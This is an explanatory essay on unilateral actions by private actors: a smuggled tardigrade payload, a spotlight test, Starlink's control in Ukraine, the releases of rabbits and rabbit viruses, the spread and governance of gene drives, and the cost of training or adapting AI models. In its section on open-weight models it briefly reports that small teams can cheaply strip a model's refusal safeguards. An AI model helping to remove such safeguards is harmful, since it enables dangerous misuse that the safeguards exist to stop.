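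The harm was probably negligible. Spivack thought the tardigrades were "most definitely still alive", according to The New Daily (2019), but they can't become active or reproduce without liquid water. The Space Review acknowledges that the international guidelines on contaminating other worlds might well have allowed them, but objects that Spivack took that decision away from the regulators.

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone broke American law. The Space Review argues that hiding an important fact from the FAA could violate federal law and could put SpaceIL and SpaceX in breach, even if neither knew. Ground Based Space Matters replies that SpaceX held the FAA licence and that its responsibility ended when it released the lander. No regulator appears to have penalised anyone.

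The FAA normally assumes that payload owners are telling the truth and doesn't open payloads to check. Although a launch site is a good place to stop a rocket, a few grams of material that the owner has deliberately hidden are hard to find there. This weakness would matter far more if the hidden cargo were dangerous.

### Spotlights over Lone Pine

On 10 October 2026, between 7 p.m. and midnight, Reflect Orbital shone two giant spotlights from a mountain road onto the valley around Lone Pine, California. DarkSky International's *A rehearsal for space mirrors leaves California rescuers unconvinced* (2026) reports that the spotlights lit an estimated 19,200 acres to twice the brightness of a full moon. That is about four times the smallest area Eärendil-1 would light.

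The company gave local astronomers no notice. County officials also seemed surprised, and it was unclear whether anyone had given permission, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Unannounced Test by Controversial “Sunlight-as-a-Service” Space Startup Shocks Astronomers*. However, the company had asked Inyo County's search-and-rescue team and a volunteer group from a neighbouring county to take part.

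The FCC's approval in July had no bearing on the test, because it covered one satellite that was still on the ground. In November, *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space* (David, 2026) gave 2027 as the date for the first launch. Spotlights on a hillside need no space licence, so any permission the company needed would have come from whoever controls the land or local lighting.

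The test did produce some evidence about the benefits. Rescuers practised searches and stretcher carries first in the dark and then under the lights. Phillip Cash, who leads operations for the volunteer group, found it easier to walk over rough ground but called the light only "marginally better" for finding people. The company had put out glossy white boxes as targets, which are easier to spot than a hiker in ordinary clothes. Cash also worried that lost people might start walking when they should stay put, and thought most rescue teams couldn't afford the service. (The spotlights shone from a low angle, so the glare was worse than it would be from a satellite overhead.)

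A few hours of light did little lasting harm, but 50,000 satellites could make the night sky three to four times brighter worldwide, according to a study by Olivier Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory. The FCC says it will judge any application for a full fleet on its own merits. But if it has no authority over the light from one mirror, it is hard to see how it would have any over the light from 50,000. Environmental groups asked the FCC in August to reverse its approval (Scripps News' *Environmental groups ask the FCC to withdraw approval for sunlight-on-demand satellite*, 2026), and DarkSky International petitioned the full commission to overturn it (SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval*, 2026).

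Paying for the damage afterwards wouldn't solve this. Hainaut told Scientific American that an operator might pay €30 million for lost telescope time, but the observations would still be gone. People abroad also have very little say. The FCC rejected petitions from the Argentine and Spanish astronomical societies because they lacked the required certifications. Even with a licence, launching Eärendil-1 would be a unilateral act from the point of view of almost everyone whose sky it might brighten.

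Reflect Orbital told Scientific American that it welcomes oversight and wants to help shape it. In October it bought two launches for later satellites from Skyroot, an Indian rocket company (David, 2026, *Sunlight for Sale*). Those satellites would still need the FCC's approval, but apparently not an FAA payload review, since the FAA does not license Indian launches. India would become a launching state and would have to decide how much oversight to require.

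### When the state needs the owner

All these companies needed more from governments than governments needed from them. SpaceX, which Musk controls through his voting power, is in a very different position. It operates Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access.

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for Starlink terminals. Musk replied within hours that the service was active in Ukraine. The Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink for communications and controlling drones, and by mid-2023 Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals, according to the New York Times.

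The best-known dispute is about a Ukrainian attack in September 2022. Sea drones loaded with explosives were heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014, when they lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. When this became public in September 2023, Musk denied that SpaceX had turned coverage off, saying it had never been on there. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without the US government's approval.

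Isaacson then corrected the account, saying he had mistakenly believed that Musk made the decision on the night of the attack. Musk had since told him that the policy was older and that he had only reaffirmed it. The Washington Post corrected the extract it had published. The corrected version is probably right about Crimea, although it rests heavily on Musk's word. In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate incident, citing three people familiar with the order who said Musk had ordered a real shutdown in late September 2022. It covered areas that included parts of the Kherson region, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

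Musk had a reasonable case for refusing. A company has no general duty to help with an attack, and he feared that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones at the end of October without a nuclear response. His fear may still have been reasonable in September, but a judgment as disputed as the risk of nuclear escalation shouldn't depend on one person. On either account of Crimea, neither the Ukrainian nor the American government made the final decision.

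Contracts partly changed this. In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to fund Starlink in Ukraine, saying that it could not keep paying indefinitely and that the service would cost nearly $400 million over the next 12 months. Musk publicly withdrew the request in October, but the Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had signed a contract for the service. According to the New York Times, the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. These were only about 1% of the terminals in the country. In September 2023 the US Space Force also signed a contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said that future contracts would need assurances that commercial services would be available in a war.

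For most of Ukraine's other terminals, the main safeguard was Musk's willingness to keep the service on. In March 2025 he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, and then promised he never would. That promise is much weaker than a contract, because he can change his mind.

The United States has far more legal power over SpaceX than Ukraine does, since the company needs American licences to launch rockets and run satellites, but that power is hard to use. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009, alleging that SpaceX had broken the terms of its licences on two launches in 2023. The fines came to less than 1% of what SpaceX charges for one Falcon 9 flight. When Donald Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts in June 2025, Musk threatened to retire Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space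 Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most of them were vital to the Defense Department and NASA.

The FCC could ground Swarm's next launches because nobody in government depended on Swarm, and all its satellites needed a radio licence and a launch site. But refusing SpaceX a licence could leave NASA without a way to fly its astronauts and the military without much of its access to orbit. Tougher licensing rules would help little, because officials would still have to be willing to enforce them. A second supplier would help more, as would contracts that settle who controls the service before a government depends on it.

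## Rabbits, viruses and gene drives that spread by themselves

With sulphur, iron or rockets, a bigger effect costs more. Someone who pays for a tenth of the sulphur gets roughly a tenth of the cooling, which fades soon after the payments stop. But someone who releases organisms that reproduce in the wild pays only for the first few.

Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, imported about 24 rabbits from England in 1859. Within a century Australia had hundreds of millions, according to the veterinary news site MRCVSonline. If the total was 400 million, the population had doubled 24 times. If Austin had started with 12 rabbits, the population would have needed one more doubling to reach the same total. A person's wealth is therefore a poor guide to how much they can change by introducing something that spreads by itself.

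### Austin's rabbits

Settlers had brought domestic rabbits to Australia from 1788, but these spread only locally, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a scientific review. Austin's rabbits were wild, and he wanted to hunt them as he had in England. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* reports that the mild winters let them breed all year, and within a decade there were millions. They ate slow-growing native plants, and the already dry topsoil eroded.

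A genetic study that Joel Alves and colleagues published in 2022 supports the story about Austin. They compared the DNA of rabbits from Australia and Europe and concluded that a single release had caused the invasion of Australia, even though people had introduced rabbits there many times over the previous 70 years. They traced the invading rabbits to south-west England, where Austin was born. They suggest that his rabbits succeeded because wild rabbits coped better with Australian conditions than domestic ones.

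A run of failed releases is weak evidence that a species is safe, because one success is enough to start an invasion. If each release has a 1% chance of succeeding, 70 releases have about an even chance of starting at least one invasion. Yet in 1859, someone who looked at the record of failed rabbit releases in Australia could reasonably have concluded that rabbits were harmless there.

Scientists later had a similar experience with myxoma virus, which causes myxomatosis and killed nearly all the European rabbits it infected. Their early field releases in Australia failed, at least partly because the sites were too dry for the mosquitoes that carry it. In December 1950 the virus escaped from one or more trial sites in the Murray Valley and crossed much of south-eastern Australia in a single summer.

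### Two infected rabbits in France

Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, read about the Australian results and decided to use the virus on his estate of about 3 square kilometres. He thought its enclosed grounds would contain the disease. On 14 June 1952 he infected two rabbits, and within six weeks 98% of the rabbits on the estate were dead, according to Futility Closet's *Hare Remover* (2009).

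Someone found an infected carcass 50 km away within four months, according to *Paul Felix Armand-Delille was a scientist who intentionally implanted a virus*. About 90% of France's rabbits had died by the end of 1954. The virus reached Britain in 1953 and spread through south-western Europe.

Hunters condemned Armand-Delille, while farmers and foresters praised him. In January 1955 a court convicted and fined him 5,000 francs, or about $14 at the time, according to an online profile, *Paul-Félix Armand-Delille*. Futility Closet gives the fine as one franc. He later received a medal with his portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other.

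Armand-Delille wanted to change only his own land, unlike someone who sets out to cool the planet. He wrongly believed the virus would stay there, so his private decision became a unilateral act affecting several countries. Asking him to defer to others on matters of common concern might not have stopped him, because he didn't intend to affect anyone else. A rule against possessing the virus might have, because the laboratory in Lausanne that supplied it could have refused.

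The virus became less effective over time. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) combined Australian tests covering 45 years in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Rabbits' genetic resistance rose quickly at first, levelled off for ten years, then rose quickly again after people introduced rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus. French rabbit numbers recovered too, although the disease still kills many rabbits in some places. So a release that nobody can recall can still achieve its purpose only temporarily.

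### New Zealand's farmers

In mid-1996 a group that included ten regional councils asked New Zealand's government to allow a different rabbit virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. A senior agriculture official refused on 2 July 1997, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) saga, a biosecurity/bio-control fiasco* (1998). Christchurch City Libraries' *Introduction into New Zealand* attributes the refusal to uncertainty about how well the disease would control rabbits in the long term and how it might affect wildlife.

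A group of farmers then smuggled the virus in and released it. By late August it was killing rabbits in Central Otago, according to Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, and it has since spread throughout the country. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment attributed the import to "a person or persons unknown" and reported that farmers had then spread the virus widely. The government later approved the spread. Nobody appears to have been charged over the import, but some of the farmers still feared prosecution when a journalist met them almost 11 years later, according to New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague*.

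The officials' doubts about the long term were reasonable. The virus greatly reduced rabbit numbers in many regions, but Landcare Research's *Evolution of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in New Zealand* reports that numbers later recovered in some areas as more rabbits developed protective antibodies.

The refusal had lasted less than two months. It could work only if every farmer who might get hold of the virus obeyed it, which is the same difficulty as in the unilateralist's curse. Defying it did not take a billionaire's wealth. Once the virus was established, the government could still punish people but had no practical way to undo the release.

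### How a gene drive spreads

Austin, Armand-Delille and the farmers all used organisms that already existed. With a gene drive, scientists could choose a genetic change and make it spread through a wild species. A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half of its offspring, but a gene drive can raise that share to more than 90%, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). Gene drives occur in nature, and scientists are now building their own.

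A mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. The most studied kind of engineered gene drive sits on one of a pair of chromosomes and cuts the matching place on the other. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. If this happens in the cells that make eggs and sperm, a mosquito that inherited one copy of the drive passes it on to nearly all its offspring.

Let q be the share of all copies of a gene that carry the drive, and let e be the chance that the copying succeeds. If mosquitoes mate at random, a fraction q² of them have two drive copies and 2q(1 − q) have one. Those with two always pass the drive on, and those with one pass it on with probability (1 + e)/2 instead of the usual 1/2. In the next generation, the share is therefore

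q' = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + e)/2 = q(1 + e(1 − q))

This assumes the drive does not harm its carriers. With e = 0.95 and a starting share of 1%, it spreads as follows.

| Generation | Share of gene copies carrying the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 9 | 98% |

An ordinary gene that made no difference to survival would stay at about 1% throughout. Releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes, for a starting share of 0.1%, would delay the result by only four generations, which is a few months for a mosquito. The method is mainly a way to change insects and other animals that breed quickly. Nine human generations would take more than two centuries, and a drive can't spread this way in bacteria because they don't reproduce sexually.

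*Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026), by the research consortium Target Malaria, describes two ways to use a gene drive against malaria. Target Malaria wants to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry the disease, for instance by spreading a genetic change that lowers their fertility. Other groups want to keep the mosquitoes but stop the malaria parasite from infecting them.

### What slows a drive down

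Nobody has released an engineered gene drive into the wild, so the evidence comes from models and captive insects. Small releases have caused captive populations to collapse, often quickly, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Drives would probably spread more slowly in the wild.

A drive spreads more slowly if it has a fitness cost, meaning that carriers leave fewer offspring. While a drive is rare, nearly every carrier has a single copy, so the drive's share grows by a factor of about (1 + e)(1 − c) per generation, where c is the fraction of offspring a carrier loses. With e = 0.95, the drive spreads as long as c is below about 49%. If c is 30%, the growth factor falls from 1.95 to about 1.37, and a tenfold increase takes about seven generations instead of three or four. A drive can therefore spread even if it does its carriers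 considerable harm, which is why it could shrink a population.

Resistance is probably the most serious obstacle. A cell sometimes repairs the cut by joining the broken ends, which can change the sequence so that the drive no longer recognises it. If the altered gene still works, mosquitoes that carry it escape the drive's harm and leave more offspring, so resistance spreads as it did among rabbits exposed to myxoma. Researchers try to prevent this by targeting sequences that can hardly change without harming the mosquito. Testing this in a cage of a few hundred mosquitoes provides only weak evidence, because a rare resistant mutation is far more likely to appear among many millions of wild ones.

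Wild mosquitoes also live in partly separate populations, some of which nearly disappear in the dry season. A drive that wipes out one village's mosquitoes may die out with them, and mosquitoes without the drive can then move in. Several species transmit malaria in Africa, so a drive that removed one of them might have little effect where another causes most of the cases.

### Drives designed to stay local

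Several designs would limit how far a drive can spread. In a split drive, the parts needed for copying are in different places in the genome and at least one follows ordinary inheritance, so the drive weakens as that part becomes rarer. A daisy-chain drive has a series of elements, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first one, so it gradually disappears and the others stop spreading in turn. A threshold drive spreads only where more than a certain share of the population already carries it, so if a few carriers wander into a neighbouring country, the drive should die out there.

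With these designs, the effect again depends partly on how much someone spends. If the threshold is 50%, they have to release about as many mosquitoes as already live in the area, and repeat this in each new area. That makes a local drive much safer to test and gives other people time to object. But someone who wants the greatest effect for the least money would have no reason to choose a local drive.

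Imperial College London's Transmission Zero project takes a related approach, developing one mosquito strain with the antimalarial change and another with the drive, according to the university's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*. The scientists plan to test the antimalarial strain alone first because, if there is a problem, the modification should die out without a drive.

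### Who could build one

Reading and writing DNA have both become far cheaper. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Writing DNA has become cheaper more slowly, from several dollars per letter in the early 2000s to roughly ten cents. At that price, 10,000 letters cost about $1,000, which more or less anyone who runs a laboratory can pay. (Cheaper reading also helps regulators, who can check wild insects for engineered DNA.)

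Besides DNA, a team has to pay for people who can reliably alter mosquito embryos and for secure rooms in which to breed the insects for many generations. It also has to know whether laboratory mosquitoes can compete for mates in the wild, where and when the target species breeds, and which other species live alongside it. Few people have all these skills, and most of them presumably work at universities and research institutes, where colleagues would notice an unexplained project.

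Target Malaria's budget gives a rough idea of what it costs to develop a gene drive. The Gates Foundation granted the project $79 million for the five years to March 2025, according to MESA's *Target Malaria*. Everyone on Forbes's list of billionaires could pay that with less than a tenth of their fortune. But the grant also covered risk assessment, trial design and work with communities, which someone acting in secret would skip. Just building a drive probably costs much less, so the expense does little to limit N.

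Skill limits who can build a gene drive far more than money does. The Gates Foundation says its support began in 2005, and 21 years later the consortium still has no drive in the field. Much of that time went on caution and getting permission, so the science alone may take less than 21 years, but the delay still suggests that a newcomer with a large fortune couldn't buy a working drive quickly. Scientists who already have a laboratory are best placed to build one alone, and they don't need a billionaire. The need for skill mainly protects against someone building the first drive. Once a strain exists, it reproduces, so keeping it secure matters more than the price of making another.

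### Target Malaria and Burkina Faso

Target Malaria is close to the opposite of a lone actor, even though its money comes from a few very large fortunes. Its core funders are the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Gates Foundation has also funded Transmission Zero since 2016. One foundation therefore has a lot of influence over which gene drives scientists develop, but it can't release any without a government's permission.

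Target Malaria planned to move towards a gene drive in stages. In 2019 it released a small number of genetically modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, the first such release in Africa, according to Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix*. The males were sterile, so they could not pass on the modification. The next stage was a "male bias" strain, whose offspring are mostly male and so mostly don't bite. This strain is self-limiting and has no gene drive. The consortium then planned to apply to import and release mosquitoes with a gene drive.

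In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release of the male-bias strain, and a national ethics committee and the local communities also agreed, according to Target Malaria. On 11 August the team released 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025). A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced it had ended the whole project. The ministry had already sealed the buildings that held the modified mosquitoes, and it said officials would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

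Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, reports that the country halted the project after a disinformation campaign and a raid on the laboratory, and that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had also openly and strongly criticised the release.

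The biosafety agency that approved the release works under the same ministry that ended the project. The agency's permits were valid, but they did not mean the government was committed to the work. The team had operated in the country since 2012 and stopped when told to. A government can fairly easily stop a project that has local staff, buildings and a reputation to protect.

New Zealand farmers released a rabbit virus after being refused permission, and their government later approved it. Target Malaria had all the required approvals but lost its project within two weeks. These are only two cases, but someone deciding whether to ask permission might wrongly conclude from them that it is better not to.

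In 2026 Target Malaria still kept all its gene drive mosquitoes in contained laboratories in Europe and the United States. It hopes to start field trials in an African country by 2030. In Uganda it is working with regulators and communities and using strains without a drive, but it has no releases planned. Target Malaria's *Unpacking how malaria innovation is researched* (2026) says there are no gene drive mosquitoes in Africa. Tanzanian scientists working with Imperial have developed what Think Global Health calls the continent's first "gene-drive-capable" mosquitoes, modified to block malaria parasites. These mosquitoes seem to be compatible with a drive but not to contain a complete one, which would make the two accounts consistent.

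### The 2018 decision and the 2025 vote

A mosquito release on land happens in some country's territory, so a government has authority over it from the start, unlike on the high seas. But the mosquitoes can then fly into a country that never agreed to the release.

In November 2018 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on gene drives. The decision, *Synthetic biology*, calls on governments to consider releases, including experimental ones, only after a scientifically sound risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Governments should also seek the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, "where appropriate". Campaigners had wanted a complete moratorium, but few expected one, according to Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*. The decision uses the language of a recommendation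 ("calls upon"), as did the members' earlier non-binding decision on ocean fertilization, and it does not clearly require the consent of neighbouring countries.

In October 2024, members of the Cartagena Protocol, a related treaty on modified organisms, welcomed guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The guidance is voluntary, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024). Much of the text of a new decision on synthetic biology was still in dispute before the convention's conference in Yerevan in October 2026, according to Third World Network, which is critical of the technology. The conference did adopt decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

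IUCN, whose members include governments and conservation groups, came much closer to a moratorium. At its congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members voted on a motion against releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in nature, including those with gene drives. They approved five amendments and then rejected the motion, according to IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025). GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) reports that it lost by a single vote. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) reports that members also adopted a policy allowing case-by-case use of synthetic biology, with 88% in favour. GMWatch campaigns against such technologies and Revive & Restore promotes them, but both describe the moratorium vote as narrow. IUCN can't bind governments or private people, so the motion would have had mostly political force.

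### A moratorium and the cost of waiting

IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), the text of the rejected motion, argues that such releases are irreversible, have unforeseeable effects and may spread uncontrollably across borders. Critics also worry about the effect on animals that eat mosquitoes. These arguments are stronger against a self-sustaining drive than against most new technologies, because the usual answer is to start with a small trial, and even a small trial of a drive that works as intended could affect a whole region. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite a bad one, but nobody has tested this in the wild, and it would leave engineered DNA behind.

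The case against a moratorium begins with malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024. Africa had about 95% of the burden, and about three-quarters of those who died there were children under five. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and parasites less sensitive to drugs. Only $3.9 billion was available for fighting malaria that year, against a target of $9.3 billion. Bed nets and spraying need new money every year, whereas a gene drive would keep working after one release. The Wildlife Conservation Society argues more broadly, in *IUCN Members Choose Science and Ethics in Landmark Vote on Synthetic Biology*, that the world can't risk rejecting tools that might protect people and nature.

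Suppose a drive has a one in four chance of working and would prevent a fifth of malaria deaths if it did. Each year of delay would then lead to about 30,000 additional deaths in expectation. Both inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out any harm the drive might do, but even a much lower toll would be serious. The estimate applies only if the moratorium causes the delay. Target Malaria doesn't expect a field trial until nearly 2030, so a pause on releases that ended before then would directly cause few deaths. A permanent ban, or a pause that drove away funders and scientists, could cause far more.

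Think Global Health proposes that independent African-led groups run the trials, with approval from national authorities, so that developers and funders don't control the trials or own the evidence. That would limit a rich donor's influence without stopping the research. But a self-sustaining drive can cross borders, so neighbouring countries should also agree before the first release. Until they do, researchers can still learn a good deal from strains without a drive and from drives designed to stay local.

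## What one person can build or run with AI

A frontier AI model is very expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, much as a gene drive is hard to build but the finished strain reproduces. A rich person who wants AI for a large project can train a frontier model, adapt an open-weight model, or rent a company's models and run many agents. These routes differ enormously in cost and in how many suppliers could stop the project by refusing to help.

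### Training a frontier model

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but we can estimate it from the training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). If each chip carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $210 million. To finish it in three months, a developer needs about 32,000 chips.

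The chip speed and rental price are assumptions, so the real cost could easily be half or twice as much. Some training runs are larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would cost about $1 billion at the same prices.

Under the one-tenth rule, about 2,000 people could pay $210 million. But that covers only the final training run, and a developer also needs money for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. If these made the whole project ten times as expensive, just over 110 people could afford it.

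A wealthy person training a large AI model alone would still need suppliers to cooperate. Only a few companies design suitable chips, and both they and the cloud providers that rent out the chips can turn a customer down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts of power, about as much as 80,000 households use. A power company therefore has to agree to supply the site. Developers can spread a run over several data centres, and newer methods let distant computers train a model over the internet, but neither reduces the total compute required.

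Skilled staff are the other bottleneck. In 2019 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the architecture, data and algorithms behind its GPT-2 model. In 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. A newcomer who can't hire these people would probably need much more compute to get the same result.

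### Why an existing capability gets cheaper

Someone who only needs a capability that already exists can wait for its price to fall. The price falls because better chips provide more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

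Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute required. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score, C. Among models that share the same training method, C rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The average k across three families of models from Meta was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. At that rate, a developer can lower ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year and keep C the same. This reduces the compute required by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

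At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three. (GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.) Under the one-tenth rule, N would rise from about 3,400 people to well over half a million. If chips also became twice as cost-effective every two years, as they did between 2006 and 2021, the cost after three years would be under $200,000. That may not happen, because demand for running AI models seems to be growing much faster than supply (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), which could keep chip rental prices high.

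The figure of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold fall per year, depending mostly on which family of models they used to estimate k. Their central estimate was ninefold when they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the cost of matching an AI capability level someone else has already reached falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results for different levels are averaged. Its overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. At 20-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $12,500 after three years, compared with $12.5 million at twofold.

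Matching an existing model may be unusually cheap because developers can train new models on the outputs of old ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, a May 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored the same as a Claude model from three months earlier, using an estimated one-eighth or so of the compute. This may overstate the difference, because Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says public estimates of the compute used for its 2026 models have typically been too high.

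More recent data suggest that progress has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published how well 13 of OpenAI's models, before any further training, predict unseen text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so the faster fall doesn't directly measure how much cheaper a given capability has become. Still, it suggests that the sixfold figure is more likely to be too low than too high for 2026.

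However, someone with a small budget may not get the full saving. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger.

### Adapting an open-weight model

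Most people don't need to pay to train a model from scratch, because they can start from an open-weight model. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of a particular task. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that small teams can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back and can only decide not to publish the next model.

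The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December by checking when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally good models in private before releasing them, so the true gap is probably wider.

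Most other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months on long tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. It found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February, but on longer simulated attacks only as well as one from the previous November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor in October. The US government's testing centre, CAISI,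 also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The three-month lag on general tests therefore understates the gap in some of the skills that worry governments most.

The strongest open-weight models are also too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even compressed to four bits (half a byte) per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A good gaming graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes, so holding the model would take at least 44 of the larger cards. A server with eight of the newer data-centre chips can just about hold it. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a billionaire can easily afford but most people can't.

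Smaller models can run on a home computer. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 17.5 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, so it can fit on one gaming graphics card. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model this size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, compared with 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.9 by April 2025, so a person with a gaming computer was at least ten months behind the most advanced models. The gap may be larger in practice, because compressing a model to four bits can make it worse and developers sometimes tune small models to do well on tests.

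One home computer also can't do much work at once. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model does not by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running many copies takes specialised chips that most people can't afford. Cloud providers that own those chips can refuse to rent them out. This is a good argument about the general public, but it is weaker for a rich person, who can buy servers and run them privately.

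### When a leader's advantage protects others

As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to train a model of a given capability. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Someone with a fixed budget can also train a better model, which they call the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had made the same distinction for reductions in the data that training requires.

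Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual whose budgets each stay constant over time. The large company reaches a new capability first, then the smaller firm and eventually the individual, but by then the large company's models are much better still. In reality, the leaders also spend more each year, which increases their lead. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4.

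Closed models' lead over open-weight models can protect other people if better models help with defence and defenders have time to use them. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had measured. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match them between August and November. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI could use their models to find security holes, and software companies could fix them. But a fix protects only those who install it, and a hospital with old computers may well take longer than seven months to do so.

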